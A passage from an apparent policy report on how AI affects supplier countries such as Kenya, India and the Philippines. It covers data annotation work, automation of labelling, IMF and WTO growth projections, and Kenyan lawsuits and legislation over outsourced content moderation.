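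Multinationals also expanded their own offices in India, which now do research, engineering and finance as well as support. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, counted more than 1,700 of these offices in 2024, with 1.9 million employees. It put the whole industry's revenue at about $283 billion in the year to March 2025.

India's history is strong evidence that routine work for foreigners does not always trap a country, but weaker evidence that India escaped dependence. A research centre in Bangalore usually belongs to a foreign company that owns its discoveries and can decide where to use them. Critics have long complained that Indian companies sell engineers' time instead of their own products. This resembles the dependent development that Evans described in Brazil. India went further than Brazil because Indian owners built the largest exporters and could invest the profits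 as they wished.

The industry's position isn't permanent either. In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services announced that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, around 2% of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch rather than AI, though AI can increasingly perform many of the company's routine services.

### Annotation beside AI developers

China's leading AI companies did not grow out of its large annotation industry. Baidu and Alibaba were already major internet companies, with engineers, money and hundreds of millions of users, when they began to need labels on a large scale. They placed much of the annotation in poorer inland regions where wages were lower. Baidu opened a large labelling centre in the northern province of Shanxi in 2018.

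China therefore shows the benefits of having AI developers in the same country, not a path from annotation to AI development. The developers' profits, taxes and engineering jobs stay in China even when the annotators earn little. Engineers and annotators share a language and a legal system, which helps when a new task needs closer cooperation. Annotation companies can also find many potential clients at home.

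The state also creates demand. In 2024 China's National Data Administration chose seven cities, including Chengdu, Hefei and Datong, to develop as annotation centres. A government plan from January 2025 set a target for the industry to grow by more than 20% a year until 2027, and encouraged public bodies to have more of their data annotated. The industry may miss that target, and officials in Datong could spend heavily on centres that soon have little work.

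The annotators have not necessarily moved up. Rest of World reported in 2023 that vocational school students were labelling data for Chinese technology companies in low-paid internships. A dependency theorist could describe Shanxi as a periphery inside China, with Beijing and Shenzhen as its core. But a student in Shanxi can move to Beijing to look for an engineering job far more easily than a student in Nairobi can move to San Francisco, and China's government can tax Baidu to pay for schools in Shanxi.

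The table compares these conditions with Kenya's.

| | Indian software, 1970s–2000s | Chinese annotation, 2010s–2020s | Kenyan annotation, 2010s–2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic customers | Few at first, mainly public bodies and large firms | Many, including leading AI developers | Few, since most clients are abroad |
| Engineering education | Elite institutes from the 1950s, then many private colleges | Very large numbers of engineering graduates | A smaller pool, part of which annotation competes for |
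| Ownership | Indian owners built the largest exporters | Mainly Chinese | Foreign owners control several large employers, as they did Sama |
| State purchasing | Some early projects, such as railway reservations | Public bodies encouraged to buy annotation | The state promotes outsourcing mainly to foreign clients |
| Timing | Programmers were scarce worldwide and code was hard to automate | Began when people drew most labels by hand | Expanded shortly before models took over much routine labelling |

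Two successes can't show which of these conditions mattered most. India's software companies earned most of their income from exports, which suggests that a large home market isn't essential at the start. State purchases were probably more useful as practice than as income. In the 1980s, for example, India's state-owned CMC built the railways' computerised reservation system, which gave its engineers a complicated project to design from beginning to end. A Kenyan ministry could offer similar practice on a small scale by hiring a local company to build a tool for reading its land records, rather than just to scan and label them.

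Both successes were locally owned, but local ownership doesn't guarantee investment. A Kenyan owner might spend the profits on flats in Nairobi, and a foreign owner might pay to train local engineers. Local ownership most clearly changes who can take the company in a new direction. Sama had its own annotation software, SamaHub, but an American company controlled it. In the liquidation, the proceeds from such assets go to creditors first, and Kenya keeps mainly what the workers learned.

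Timing is the hardest condition for a new supplier to copy. Indian programmers had several decades in which clients needed more people every year to write routine code, while annotators have had much less time.

### Models that label

*Segment Anything*, which Kirillov and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, shows how quickly people can drop out of a labelling process. The researchers wanted a model that could trace the outline of any object in a photograph, and they used each version of it to help make the training data for the next:

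1. Annotators clicked on objects, an early model proposed outlines, and the annotators corrected them. As the model improved, the average time per outline fell from 34 seconds to 14.
2. The model outlined the objects it was confident about, and annotators added the ones it had missed. The first two stages produced about 10 million outlines.
3. The model outlined everything in 11 million photographs on its own.

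The final dataset had 1.1 billion outlines, and the model made 99.1% of them without human help. At 34 seconds each, people would have needed more than 10 million hours to draw them all, or about 5,000 years of full-time work. Meta would never have paid people to draw that many outlines, so the figure doesn't measure lost jobs. Cheaper labels can lead developers to use many more of them, but if people make only 1% of the labels, a developer has to use 100 times as many to keep the same number of annotators busy.

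Text labelling changed at about the same time. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on tasks such as deciding what a tweet was about or which side it took. Measured against the labels of trained research assistants, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers on average. It cost less than a third of a cent per label, about a thirtieth of what the workers cost. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than the version tested.

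The comparison used short English-language texts and a marketplace known for careless work, so it is weaker evidence about experienced office teams or languages with little online text. People still check samples of the labels models produce, but a developer needs far fewer people to check one label in a hundred than to make all hundred.

Staff cuts in 2025 followed the same pattern. In September, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off at least 500 general annotators, about a third of its annotation team, and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* describes shorter contracts and shrinking margins for outsourcing companies whose clients need fewer people.

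Not all of the 1,108 redundancies at Sama can be attributed to automation. Meta gave a different reason, and the footage from its glasses was new material that people were still labelling in 2026. Automation may have made Sama easier to drop, because a client with other ways to get labels has less need to repair an embarrassing relationship.

### Who gets the specialist work

Developers still pay people for data. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on human experts and simulated training environments, and about $8 billion in 2030. Much of the money goes to work that models can't yet check reliably. For example, a lawyer may write a difficult contract problem and list the points a good answer must include. The developer then has the model attempt the problem many times, scores each attempt against the list, and adjusts the model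 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

This work pays much better than drawing boxes. Mercor, an American company that recruits experts for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid contractors more than $85 an hour on average. One hour at that rate is more than a quarter of a month's pay at Sama during the trial. The same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models.

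At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI once paid Sama, $1 billion would buy 80 million hours of work, or a year's work for 40,000 people at 2,000 hours each. At $85 an hour, before the recruiter's fee, it would buy fewer than 12 million hours, or a year's work for about 5,900 people.

The work may also be irregular. Mercor said it had more than 30,000 experts and paid out over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, this comes to

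$1,500,000 / $85 / 30,000 ≈ 0.6 hours a day

or about 35 minutes each. Some of the experts were probably inactive and others nearly full-time, but the average suits a lawyer with another job better than someone who needs a wage.

Supplier countries seem to get an uneven share of these tasks. Developers often want people who know American law, medicine or finance, and those people mostly live in the United States. Software work is easier to buy abroad, because code can be tested by running it and programming languages are the same everywhere. The vendor for *OSWorld-Pro*, the test of AI agents that operate computers, found more than half of its annotators in India. One project can't establish each country's share of the market, but India is an obvious beneficiary because it already has millions of engineers and companies that know how to recruit them.

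Madagascar and Kenya have a harder task. Their graduates can rate answers in French, Malagasy or Swahili, and their doctors know diseases that few American doctors have treated. A developer might pay well for that knowledge but need only a few dozen people. Specialist work could therefore raise the pay of a small group in Nairobi while most former image labellers go back to ordinary jobs.

### Insecurity and lock-in

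Sama's workers lost jobs they wanted to keep, which is nearly the opposite of lock-in. Dependence on an insecure role better describes the company's closure. Dependency theory predicts part of this, since Meta could end the contract and Sama could do little about it. The closure gives much less support to the theory's claim that subordinate roles persist.

A country could remain a supplier of data and labour even though each kind of job is short-lived. Kenya might lose image labelling, attract model evaluation, lose that as well and replace it with the next task that AI can't do, without ever building many AI products. Its position in 2030 would then look much the same as in 2018. But this could happen simply because Kenya lacked capital and cheap computing power, which it would also have lacked without annotation work.

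Government policy could turn that persistence into lock-in. President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in IT-enabled services, including outsourcing. Weeks before Sama's redundancies, the government announced that ADEC Innovations would invest $10 million, a pledge tied to 2,000 jobs. If such promises led Kenya to spend its training budget on basic data work instead of engineering, or to resist labour rules that might also help its own software firms, its role as a supplier would make it harder to move into other roles. Neither promise shows that this has happened.

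Chile had a similar experience when manufacturers elsewhere began making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, which replaced its nitrate exports. Taxes on those exports had once provided about half of government revenue. The change ended Chile's dependence on nitrates, but the adjustment was painful because the country had organised its public finances, railways and towns around them. Kenya has built far less around annotation, so losing the work is likely to harm the country less, although this does not help former annotators who need the income.

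### The cases nobody writes about

Sama is well known partly because so much went wrong there. It had American clients, lawsuits, a randomised trial and workers who spoke to journalists in English. An annotation company in Antananarivo that closed quietly in 2024, or one that gradually became a software firm, would probably not appear in *Time*. Judging the industry by Sama may therefore exaggerate how often companies fail, especially in public.

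The Indian and Chinese cases can mislead in the other direction, because writers choose them after learning that they succeeded. Suppose 30 countries had good engineering colleges and only three of them developed large software industries. Someone who studied only those three would find good colleges in every case and miss the 27 countries where good colleges were not enough. India and China also have more than a billion people each, and so have more engineers and customers than almost any supplier country could have.

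A fairer test would start with a list of every annotation company operating in, say, Kenya, Madagascar, Egypt and the Philippines in 2018. Researchers would record which had closed by 2026, which still did the same work for the same kind of client, and which sold products of their own. They could then check whether companies with local owners or domestic customers had done better.

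## Projections of how AI's gains will be shared between countries

Kenya could lose all of its annotation work and still gain from AI if its clinics, farms and software companies used the technology well. Economists have built several models to project which countries will gain most. Each covers only some of the ways AI could change a supplier country's income, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions.

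### Five channels

AI can affect a supplier country's income through at least five channels. The figures below are rough, and use the earlier estimates for Kenya and the Philippines:

- Wages from data work: the gain for 100,000 Kenyan annotators would be about $114 million a year.
- Lost outsourcing exports: losing a quarter of its outsourcing revenue would cost the Philippines about 2% of GDP, minus whatever the former staff earned in other jobs.
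- Cheaper AI services: if AI made the whole Kenyan economy 1% more productive, the gain would be about $1.4 billion a year.
- Profits paid abroad: if 1.5 million Kenyans, about 3% of the population, each paid $20 a month for an AI subscription, they would spend $360 million a year. That is about as much as the 100,000 annotators would earn. Part of the money would cover the developers' costs, and the rest would be profit.
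- Tax revenue: Kenya's 16% value-added tax would raise about $58 million on those subscriptions, compared with $108 million from the annotators at the 30% rate assumed earlier. The net gain would be smaller if people cut their spending on other taxed goods to pay for AI.

A country could therefore gain many times more from using AI than from annotating data for it. But the gains from using it are much less certain, because a country has to adopt the technology successfully before it becomes more productive.

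### When labour becomes less valuable

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that AI could make some poor countries poorer in absolute terms. Many of these countries compete in world markets through cheap labour. If AI reduces the demand for labour everywhere, the price of their main export falls.

In their model, a poor country exports simple goods made with raw labour, and richer countries combine these goods with capital. Capital here includes the skills of trained workers as well as machines. World output is

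Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is raw labour, and α is capital's share of income. The wage is labour's share of output divided by the number of workers:

w = (1 − α) × Y / L

It is also the poor country's terms of trade, because the country sells labour and buys finished goods. AI raises α by letting capital do tasks that workers used to do. This makes the world richer but gives labour a smaller share of the income.

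Suppose there are two units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output grows by 7%, but the wage falls by 11%, from 0.79 to 0.71, and so does the income of a country that sells only labour. With eight units of capital per worker, the wage would instead rise by about 3%, because labour would be scarce enough for workers to benefit from the extra output.

The loss may also be temporary. AI makes capital more profitable, so people invest more, and the extra capital raises wages. In the example, if investment continues until the return on capital falls to its original level, capital per worker will reach about 3.6 units and the wage will be 20% higher than before AI. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this recovery can fail if production also needs something that investment can't increase, such as land or natural resources, because its owners may take the gains. Unskilled workers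 can also lose permanently if skilled workers capture the benefits.

The model doesn't predict how long the recovery would take, which matters greatly to a country near subsistence. A government could tax the people in its own country who gain and compensate those who lose, but no government can do this when the winners live in California and the losers in Madagascar.

### Capital that flows to richer countries

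Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), use a model with one rich region and one poor region. Both can invest in "robots", a term that covers AI software as well as machines. Employers in the rich region have more reason to do so because their workers cost more:

(robots per worker, rich) / (robots per worker, poor) = (wage, rich / wage, poor)^σ

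The exponent σ measures how easily robots can replace workers. If wages are ten times higher in the rich region, it uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1 and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

The paper then models a doubling of robot productivity in both regions. With σ at 3, GDP per person eventually rises by about 39% in the rich region and by much less in the poor region, which had few robots to improve. Before that, GDP in the poor region falls, because robots have become so profitable in the rich region that savers in the poor region lend their money there instead of investing at home. These savers later receive interest, so people in the poor region can eventually consume more than they produce. If the poor region blocks the outflow of capital, it avoids most of the slump but loses most of this later benefit.

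The experience of a country that lends abroad is a poor guide for a country such as Kenya, which borrows more from abroad than it lends. Competition for capital would probably mean higher interest rates or fewer foreign investors for Kenya, without any later income from robots in America.

Another version of the model has two industries, and robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor region specialises in the industry that needs more unskilled labour. When robots improve, the price of that industry's product falls, the rich region makes more of the product itself, and the poor region's GDP can fall permanently. Something similar happens when a developer in San Francisco uses an AI model to label photographs that it would once have sent to Nairobi.

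These results depend on σ being greater than 1. If it equals 1, both regions gain in the same proportion. Alonso and colleagues suggest a value between 1.5 and 3, partly because factories in high-wage countries use more industrial robots. They don't claim to have estimated it rigorously, and evidence from factory robots may not apply to software that anyone with a phone can use.

### The IMF's projections

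Newer studies attach figures to particular groups of countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF study subtitled "Mind the Gap", start with an estimate of how much AI will raise productivity in a benchmark country. They then adjust it for every other region:

g = (P × E) / (P_b × E_b) × A × g_b

Here g is the region's productivity gain and g_b is the benchmark country's. P measures preparedness, which includes internet infrastructure, skills and regulation. E is exposure, the share of jobs that AI could strongly affect, and A is access to AI technology. In low-income countries, services that are not traded, such as health and education, score 0.47 for exposure and 0.35 for preparedness. The American scores are 0.67 and 0.77. With full access, the gain in these services is therefore only 32% of the American one:

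(0.35 × 0.47) / (0.77 × 0.67) = 0.32

Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into a model of the world economy, using low and high estimates of AI's effect on productivity. The table shows how much higher GDP would be after ten years with AI than without it.

| Region | Countries in it | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| China | | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies, mainly in Asia | India, Pakistan, the Philippines | 1.0% | 3.0% |
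| Emerging economies, mainly in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Low-income countries | Bangladesh, Nigeria, Senegal | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Rest of the world | Kenya, Madagascar, Venezuela | 0.7% | 2.2% |

Every region gains, but the United States gains at least twice as much as the last two groups. If restrictions on chips and other technology halved the productivity gains of poorer countries, the United States would gain more than three times as much as low-income countries. Better preparedness in poorer countries would narrow the gap but not close it.

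The result for Kenya is weak evidence about Kenya itself. The study assigned the "rest of the world" the exposure and preparedness scores of the low-income group, so Kenya and Madagascar have the same scores despite their very different technology sectors.

In the study's projections, AI also makes American health care, education and other local services cheaper, so the dollar loses some of its value in real terms. It falls most against the currencies of poorer countries, which makes their exports less competitive. Exporters in a supplier country could therefore face a mild form of the problem that Dutch disease causes for exporters, even if the country has had no boom.

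### The WTO's projections

The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* projects larger gains over a longer period. It estimates how much AI would add to GDP between 2025 and 2040 in four scenarios.

| Scenario | Low-income | Middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology diverges | 7.6% | 10.6% | 13.7% |
| Poorer countries close half the gap in digital infrastructure | 11.0% | 12.4% | 12.2% |
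| They also match the leaders' productivity in tasks done with AI | 15.3% | About 14% | 12.4% |
| They close half the infrastructure gap and catch up in producing AI services | 11.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% |

Low-income countries gain the least in the first scenario and the most in the third. The fourth scenario is especially relevant to supplier countries. Becoming better at producing AI services adds almost nothing to the gains from better infrastructure, while becoming better at using AI adds more than four percentage points for low-income countries. If this is right, a country could do well without building a leading model. But the projections are for GDP, so they can't show whether a country that imports its AI has less influence over prices or rules.

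The WTO credits digital infrastructure with much of the improvement between the first two scenarios. But according to an article on eTrade for all, the second (catch-up) scenario also replaces "advanced AI", which mostly helps highly skilled workers, with "basic AI", which does more for everyone else. This is why rich countries gain less in the second scenario than in the first. Better internet connections alone might therefore help poor countries less than the table suggests.

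The model starts from an optimistic estimate of American productivity growth, and some of its assumptions about trade come from a survey of businesses. For example, it assumes that AI will cut translation-related costs by 25.5%. In May 2026, slides for the WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) still used the 2025 projections, which show income from capital rising by 17–18%, compared with 6–7% for low-skilled workers and about 3% for other workers. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025), the working paper behind the projections, finds the same shift towards capital. A country whose people own little capital would receive less of the gain than its GDP suggests.

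In the IMF working paper *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that richer economies tend to adopt AI earlier, which could create temporary but long-lasting gaps. In another IMF working paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) suggest that access to AI may not be enough for countries with low education and skills. They recommend making AI cheaper to learn and use in those countries.

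### What the models leave out

None of the four main models has a country whose role is to supply data or annotation. Korinek and Stiglitz come closest, because their poor country exports labour. But that labour competes with AI rather than helping to build it, so an AI boom can't raise demand for the labour as it did for annotation. The WTO reports results for AI exporters and AI importers, but not separately for countries that supply AI's inputs.

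| Channel | Korinek and Stiglitz | Alonso and colleagues | Cerutti and colleagues | WTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages from data work | Only as labour in general | Only as labour in general | No separate sector | No separate results |
| Lost outsourcing exports | Yes, as a lower price for labour | Yes, in the two-industry version | No | Partly, within digital services as a whole |
| Cheaper AI services | Only as higher world output | Yes, as better robots | Yes, as higher productivity | Yes |
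| Profits paid abroad | Discussed, but not in the equations | No; the poor region earns interest | No | Not deducted from GDP |
| Tax revenue | Discussed as a remedy | No | General taxes only | No separate results |

The IMF's 2025 study is seriously flawed as a projection for the Philippines because of how it treats outsourcing. It puts administrative and support services, the category that includes call centres, in the sector that doesn't trade with other countries. It also assumes that jobs more exposed to AI bring larger productivity gains. A call centre full of exposed jobs therefore raises the projected gain, even though its American client might replace it with software. Losing a quarter of outsourcing revenue would cancel about two thirds of the 3.0% gain projected for the Philippines' group until the staff found other work.

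The missing profits matter more for countries that buy a lot of AI. GDP, like the domestic content of Philippine exports, includes income that belongs to foreigners. Suppose AI makes a Kenyan bank's work worth $10 million more a year, and the bank pays an American developer $4 million for it. Kenya's GDP rises by $6 million, because the payment is an import. But if the developer provides the service through a Kenyan subsidiary with no local costs, GDP rises by $10 million, although $4 million still leaves the country as profit. National income, which deducts such profits, would better measure Kenya's gain.

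Data work affects the totals less than outsourcing does. Even at the IMF's low estimate for Kenya's group, 0.7% of GDP, Kenya would gain about $950 million a year, roughly eight times what the 100,000 annotators would gain. Leaving annotation out of a projection for Kenya is therefore a small error compared with leaving outsourcing out of one for the Philippines.

### Who uses AI and who has the computers

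How much supplier countries benefit from AI depends on how many of their people use it. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) reports in *The Next Great Divergence* that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years. Nearly 70% of them live in developing countries, but these countries have more than four fifths of the world's population, so people in rich countries are about twice as likely to use AI. In some high-income economies two thirds of people use it, compared with around 5% in many low-income countries. In the report's press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), UNDP warns that these unequal starting points could widen the gaps between countries unless governments act.

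Use of Anthropic's Claude shows the same pattern. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was about 3.6 for the United States, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. India still had the second-highest total use because of its large population. The index covers only Claude, so it could miss heavy use of a free chatbot from another company.

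Computing capacity is even more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China 15%. The dataset covers only a fraction of the world's AI computers. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

A Kenyan company can use a chatbot without a data centre in Nairobi, because it can rent computing power abroad. But it has to pay in foreign currency, and another government's export controls could cut it off. Local computing capacity matters more for training models on confidential records or in languages that foreign developers neglect.

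Countries that make the equipment for AI are already gaining. According to the WTO, trade in goods AI depends on, including raw materials and equipment, grew by 21.9% in 2025 to $4.18 trillion, about 17% of world trade. A country that exports copper or chips may therefore earn far more from AI than one that exports data annotation.

### Could AI spread expertise faster?

Optimists think AI could help poor countries catch up by providing expertise they lack. For example, a nurse at a village clinic that can't hire a specialist can use a phone to ask an AI model for advice. Earlier technologies often needed expensive equipment in each place, while AI can use phones and networks that people already have. Cerutti and colleagues compare this with M-Pesa, the mobile-payment system that let Kenyans send and save money without a bank branch.

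Some of the best evidence comes from supplier countries. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,200 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. An AI assistant that suggested replies helped them resolve 14% more problems an hour. Beginners and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly changed. A 2025 study by OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health covered nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, although patients did not report significantly better outcomes.

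Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, it had no effect on revenue or profit. In the first version of the results, owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 20%, while those who were struggling did about 10% worse. This fits Imam and Temple's recommendation to reduce the cost of learning to use AI, because owners still have to recognise which of the adviser's suggestions are good.

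Higher productivity may not raise a supplier country's income either. If call-centre agents resolve 14% more problems an hour, the client needs about 12% fewer hours to resolve the same number. The Philippines gains if the lower cost attracts more work or the agents get a rise. If the client orders fewer hours instead, the gain goes abroad, as it did when better software halved the price of a label in the earlier example.

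The effect on jobs could also differ between rich and poor countries. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) classes AI as basic or advanced relative to the work people did before it arrived. A model that counts as basic in a rich country may take over routine tasks there and push people towards harder problems. The same model may count as advanced in a poorer country and push people from problem-solving into routine work. For example, a Kenyan analyst might end up checking AI's answers, though a Kenyan nurse might become more capable with it.

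### Projections based on older AI

Most of these projections use evidence about AI from 2023 or earlier. For example, the WTO figures start from an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, which Cerutti and colleagues describe. It assumes that AI can affect 60% of tasks, that using it will be profitable in half of those, and that it will reduce their labour costs by 40%:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12%

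Because labour is only part of the cost of production, this gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years. The 40% comes from early experiments with programmers, writers and customer-support staff, in which AI mostly suggested text or code for a person to check. Leading models in late 2026 can often complete a day's programming work on their own. If AI were profitable in 80% of the affected tasks and saved 60% of their labour costs, the same method would give a gain of about 16%.

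A larger productivity gain would not change the IMF's ranking of countries, because its formula gives each region a fixed fraction of the benchmark. But it would widen the absolute gap between the United States and low-income countries, which is 0.9 percentage points of GDP in the low estimate and 2.7 in the high one. If GDP rose in proportion to the larger productivity gain, the high estimate would be about 13% for the United States and 6.5% for low-income countries, a gap of 6.5 points.

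Companies may take years to reorganise around a new AI model, so capability can grow much faster than productivity. Some economic effects may also arrive sooner than others. An American company can cancel a call-centre contract in Manila within months of finding a model that does the job, while a Philippine hospital may need years to connect its records, train its staff and make good use of the same model. Faster AI progress could therefore bring losses to supplier countries well before gains.

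## Disputes and deals over data and data work

Supplier countries can act before those losses occur. Their governments can tax data work, give workers more rights or charge for public records, and workers can sue the companies that benefit from their labour. Most of these measures raise a developer's costs, so their success depends on how easily the developer can buy the same data or labour elsewhere.

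### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that host governments gain power over mining companies as time passes. Before a company invests, it can choose between several countries, so a government that wants the mine has to offer low taxes. The company can't move the mine once it's built, so the government can then demand better terms. Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain".

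Suppose a copper mine costs $1 billion to build. It then sells $200 million of copper a year and costs $50 million a year to run. The company will invest only if it expects to keep $120 million a year, so before construction the government can ask for at most

200 − 50 − 120 = $30 million a year

After construction, the company can't get its $1 billion back by closing the mine, so it will keep operating as long as the tax is below $150 million. Chile bought majority stakes in its large American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971. A government that takes over mines may struggle to attract another, and companies may stop maintaining the ones they have.

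Annotation needs very little equipment. If a computer and desk cost $1,000 per worker, equipping an office of 500 people would cost $500,000, a little over three months of their pay at the rates in the Sama trial. The outsourcing company usually pays for this, so the developer has even less to lose by leaving. The developer has paid to train the team, but it can reuse its instructions in another country.

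The supplier country may have invested more than its client. Workers have spent years learning to annotate, and the government may have built internet cables or promised voters jobs. The country's bargaining power could therefore fall over time, the reverse of what Vernon described for mines.

### An extra 20 cents an hour

Suppose an hour of annotation costs a developer $2.00 in one country. Another country charges $2.10, and moving the work there would add 10 cents an hour, for a total of $2.20. A tax or labour rule that adds more than 20 cents in the first country gives the developer a reason to leave:

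room for a tax or rule = cost elsewhere, including moving − cost at home

The cost of moving, per hour of work, depends on how many hours remain in the contract. If training and testing a new team costs $100,000, moving adds 10 cents an hour to a contract with a million hours left and $1 an hour to one with 100,000 hours left. A government therefore has more room to demand better terms as a contract runs out, but loses it when the developer decides where to place the next one.

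The table shows how other conditions change the result.

| Situation | Cost elsewhere, including moving | Room for a tax or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simple labels of equal quality | $2.20 | $0.20 |
| A tenth of the work done elsewhere has to be repeated | $2.41 | $0.41 |
| The task needs a language whose speakers cost more elsewhere | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| The second country adopts the same rule, and a third would cost $2.35 | $2.35 | $0.35 |
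| An AI model can do the task | $2.05 | $0.05 |

A common regional rule helps because it raises the price in both countries. If a rule added 30 cents to the price, the first country would lose the work by adopting it alone, but not if the second country adopted it too. Both countries' prices would still have to stay below the third country's, and no regional agreement can raise the price of an AI model that does the same work.

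The outsourcing company might also absorb the cost. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for an hour of work in 2021, so 20 cents would have added only 1.6% to the price. Sama's profit margin is undisclosed, so it is unclear whether the company could have absorbed that.

### Kenyan workers against Meta

Kenya has been the main place where workers have tested whether they can hold a lead firm responsible for conditions at its contractor. Daniel Motaung, whom Meta's contractor Sama dismissed after he tried to unionise its moderators, sued in May 2022. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that another 43 moderators sued in March 2023. The moderators argued that Meta was responsible because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over a foreign company.

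The workers have mostly won on that point. In 2023 a Kenyan court described Meta as the moderators' "true employer" (Sajjad, 2025, *Securing US AI Supply Chains*), though this was an interim ruling. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the moderators, by then more than 180, could sue Meta in Kenya. According to Nation, their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, thinks a final victory could make technology companies liable for wrongdoing inside their contractors' offices.

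The former moderators have won the right to sue but have so far received no compensation. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for payments to affected workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). Another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

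Data work also gave Kenyan courts power over a dispute unrelated to pay. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan constitutional rights group allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court accepted the case because Facebook had a content-review centre in Nairobi when they filed it in December 2022. Meta told the court that Sama stopped this work three months later. If the petitioners had filed after the centre closed, they might not have had this link to Kenya. A country that loses data work can therefore also lose legal power over the foreign company the work was done for.

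Workers have also organised outside the courts. Former Sama staff helped found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. In *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary by one of the founders, Mathenge says the union's demands include living wages, training and better chances of promotion. Annotators in Kenya have a separate group, the Data Labelers Association. In an open letter before President William Ruto's state visit to Washington in 2024, nearly 100 Kenyan technology workers accused American companies of abusing African workers.

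The moderators' union has helped to produce evidence that outsourcing companies would rather keep private. Members use data protection law to request the records their employers hold on them, such as productivity scores and screen time. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) describes this as a way to document working conditions where labour law is weak. It says the requests have legal force only under European privacy law, but Kenya's Data Protection Act also gives people a right to access their data. Such records can support a lawsuit, but they don't give the union power over Meta's next contract. A strike by one office would do little if the company could send the work to another country.

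### A law to attract outsourcing

Kenya's government has sided largely with the employers. In December 2024 President Ruto told representatives of Sama that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". He also said the company had planned to move to Uganda because of its trouble in Kenya, according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*.

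The law had not yet changed. Ruto was referring to the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which covers subjects from banking to outsourcing. *Legal Alert* (2024), by the law firm Spencer West, explains that the bill would recognise people who work remotely for outsourcing companies as employees. The bill would also make the outsourcing company responsible for their claims, even if another firm benefited from the work.

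Some workers could gain from the bill, since a remote annotator would know which employer to sue. But it defines the employer as whoever signed the employment contract, and developers rarely sign one. Otieno and colleagues conclude that the bill would in effect free Meta from liability. Sama is now in liquidation, so a worker who could sue only Sama might win a judgment but collect very little.

Thirty-six digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, arguing that the Senate had not consulted the public properly. Kipruto (2026) reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that the court dismissed the petition in June 2026 because the bill was not yet law. Parliament approved the outsourcing provisions that August. A bill also needs the president's assent before it takes effect, and workers can challenge it again once it does.

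### Rules in the buyers' countries

If a rule applied to the companies that buy data work, wherever it is done, they would find it harder to escape the rule by moving work from Nairobi to Accra. GIZ compares four European laws that require large companies to check their suppliers for abuses.

| Law | What it requires | Why data work may escape it |
|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | Companies must find and address harm along their value chains | It covers only large companies and takes effect in stages |
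| German supply chain act | Companies must assess risks and provide a complaints procedure | It focuses on direct suppliers |
| French vigilance law | Companies must publish and carry out a prevention plan | It suits established suppliers better than platforms |
| Norwegian transparency act | Companies must answer requests for information within three weeks | It doesn't require details such as pay per task |

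In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to narrow the directive further, to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. It would still cover the largest developers but exclude many vendors.

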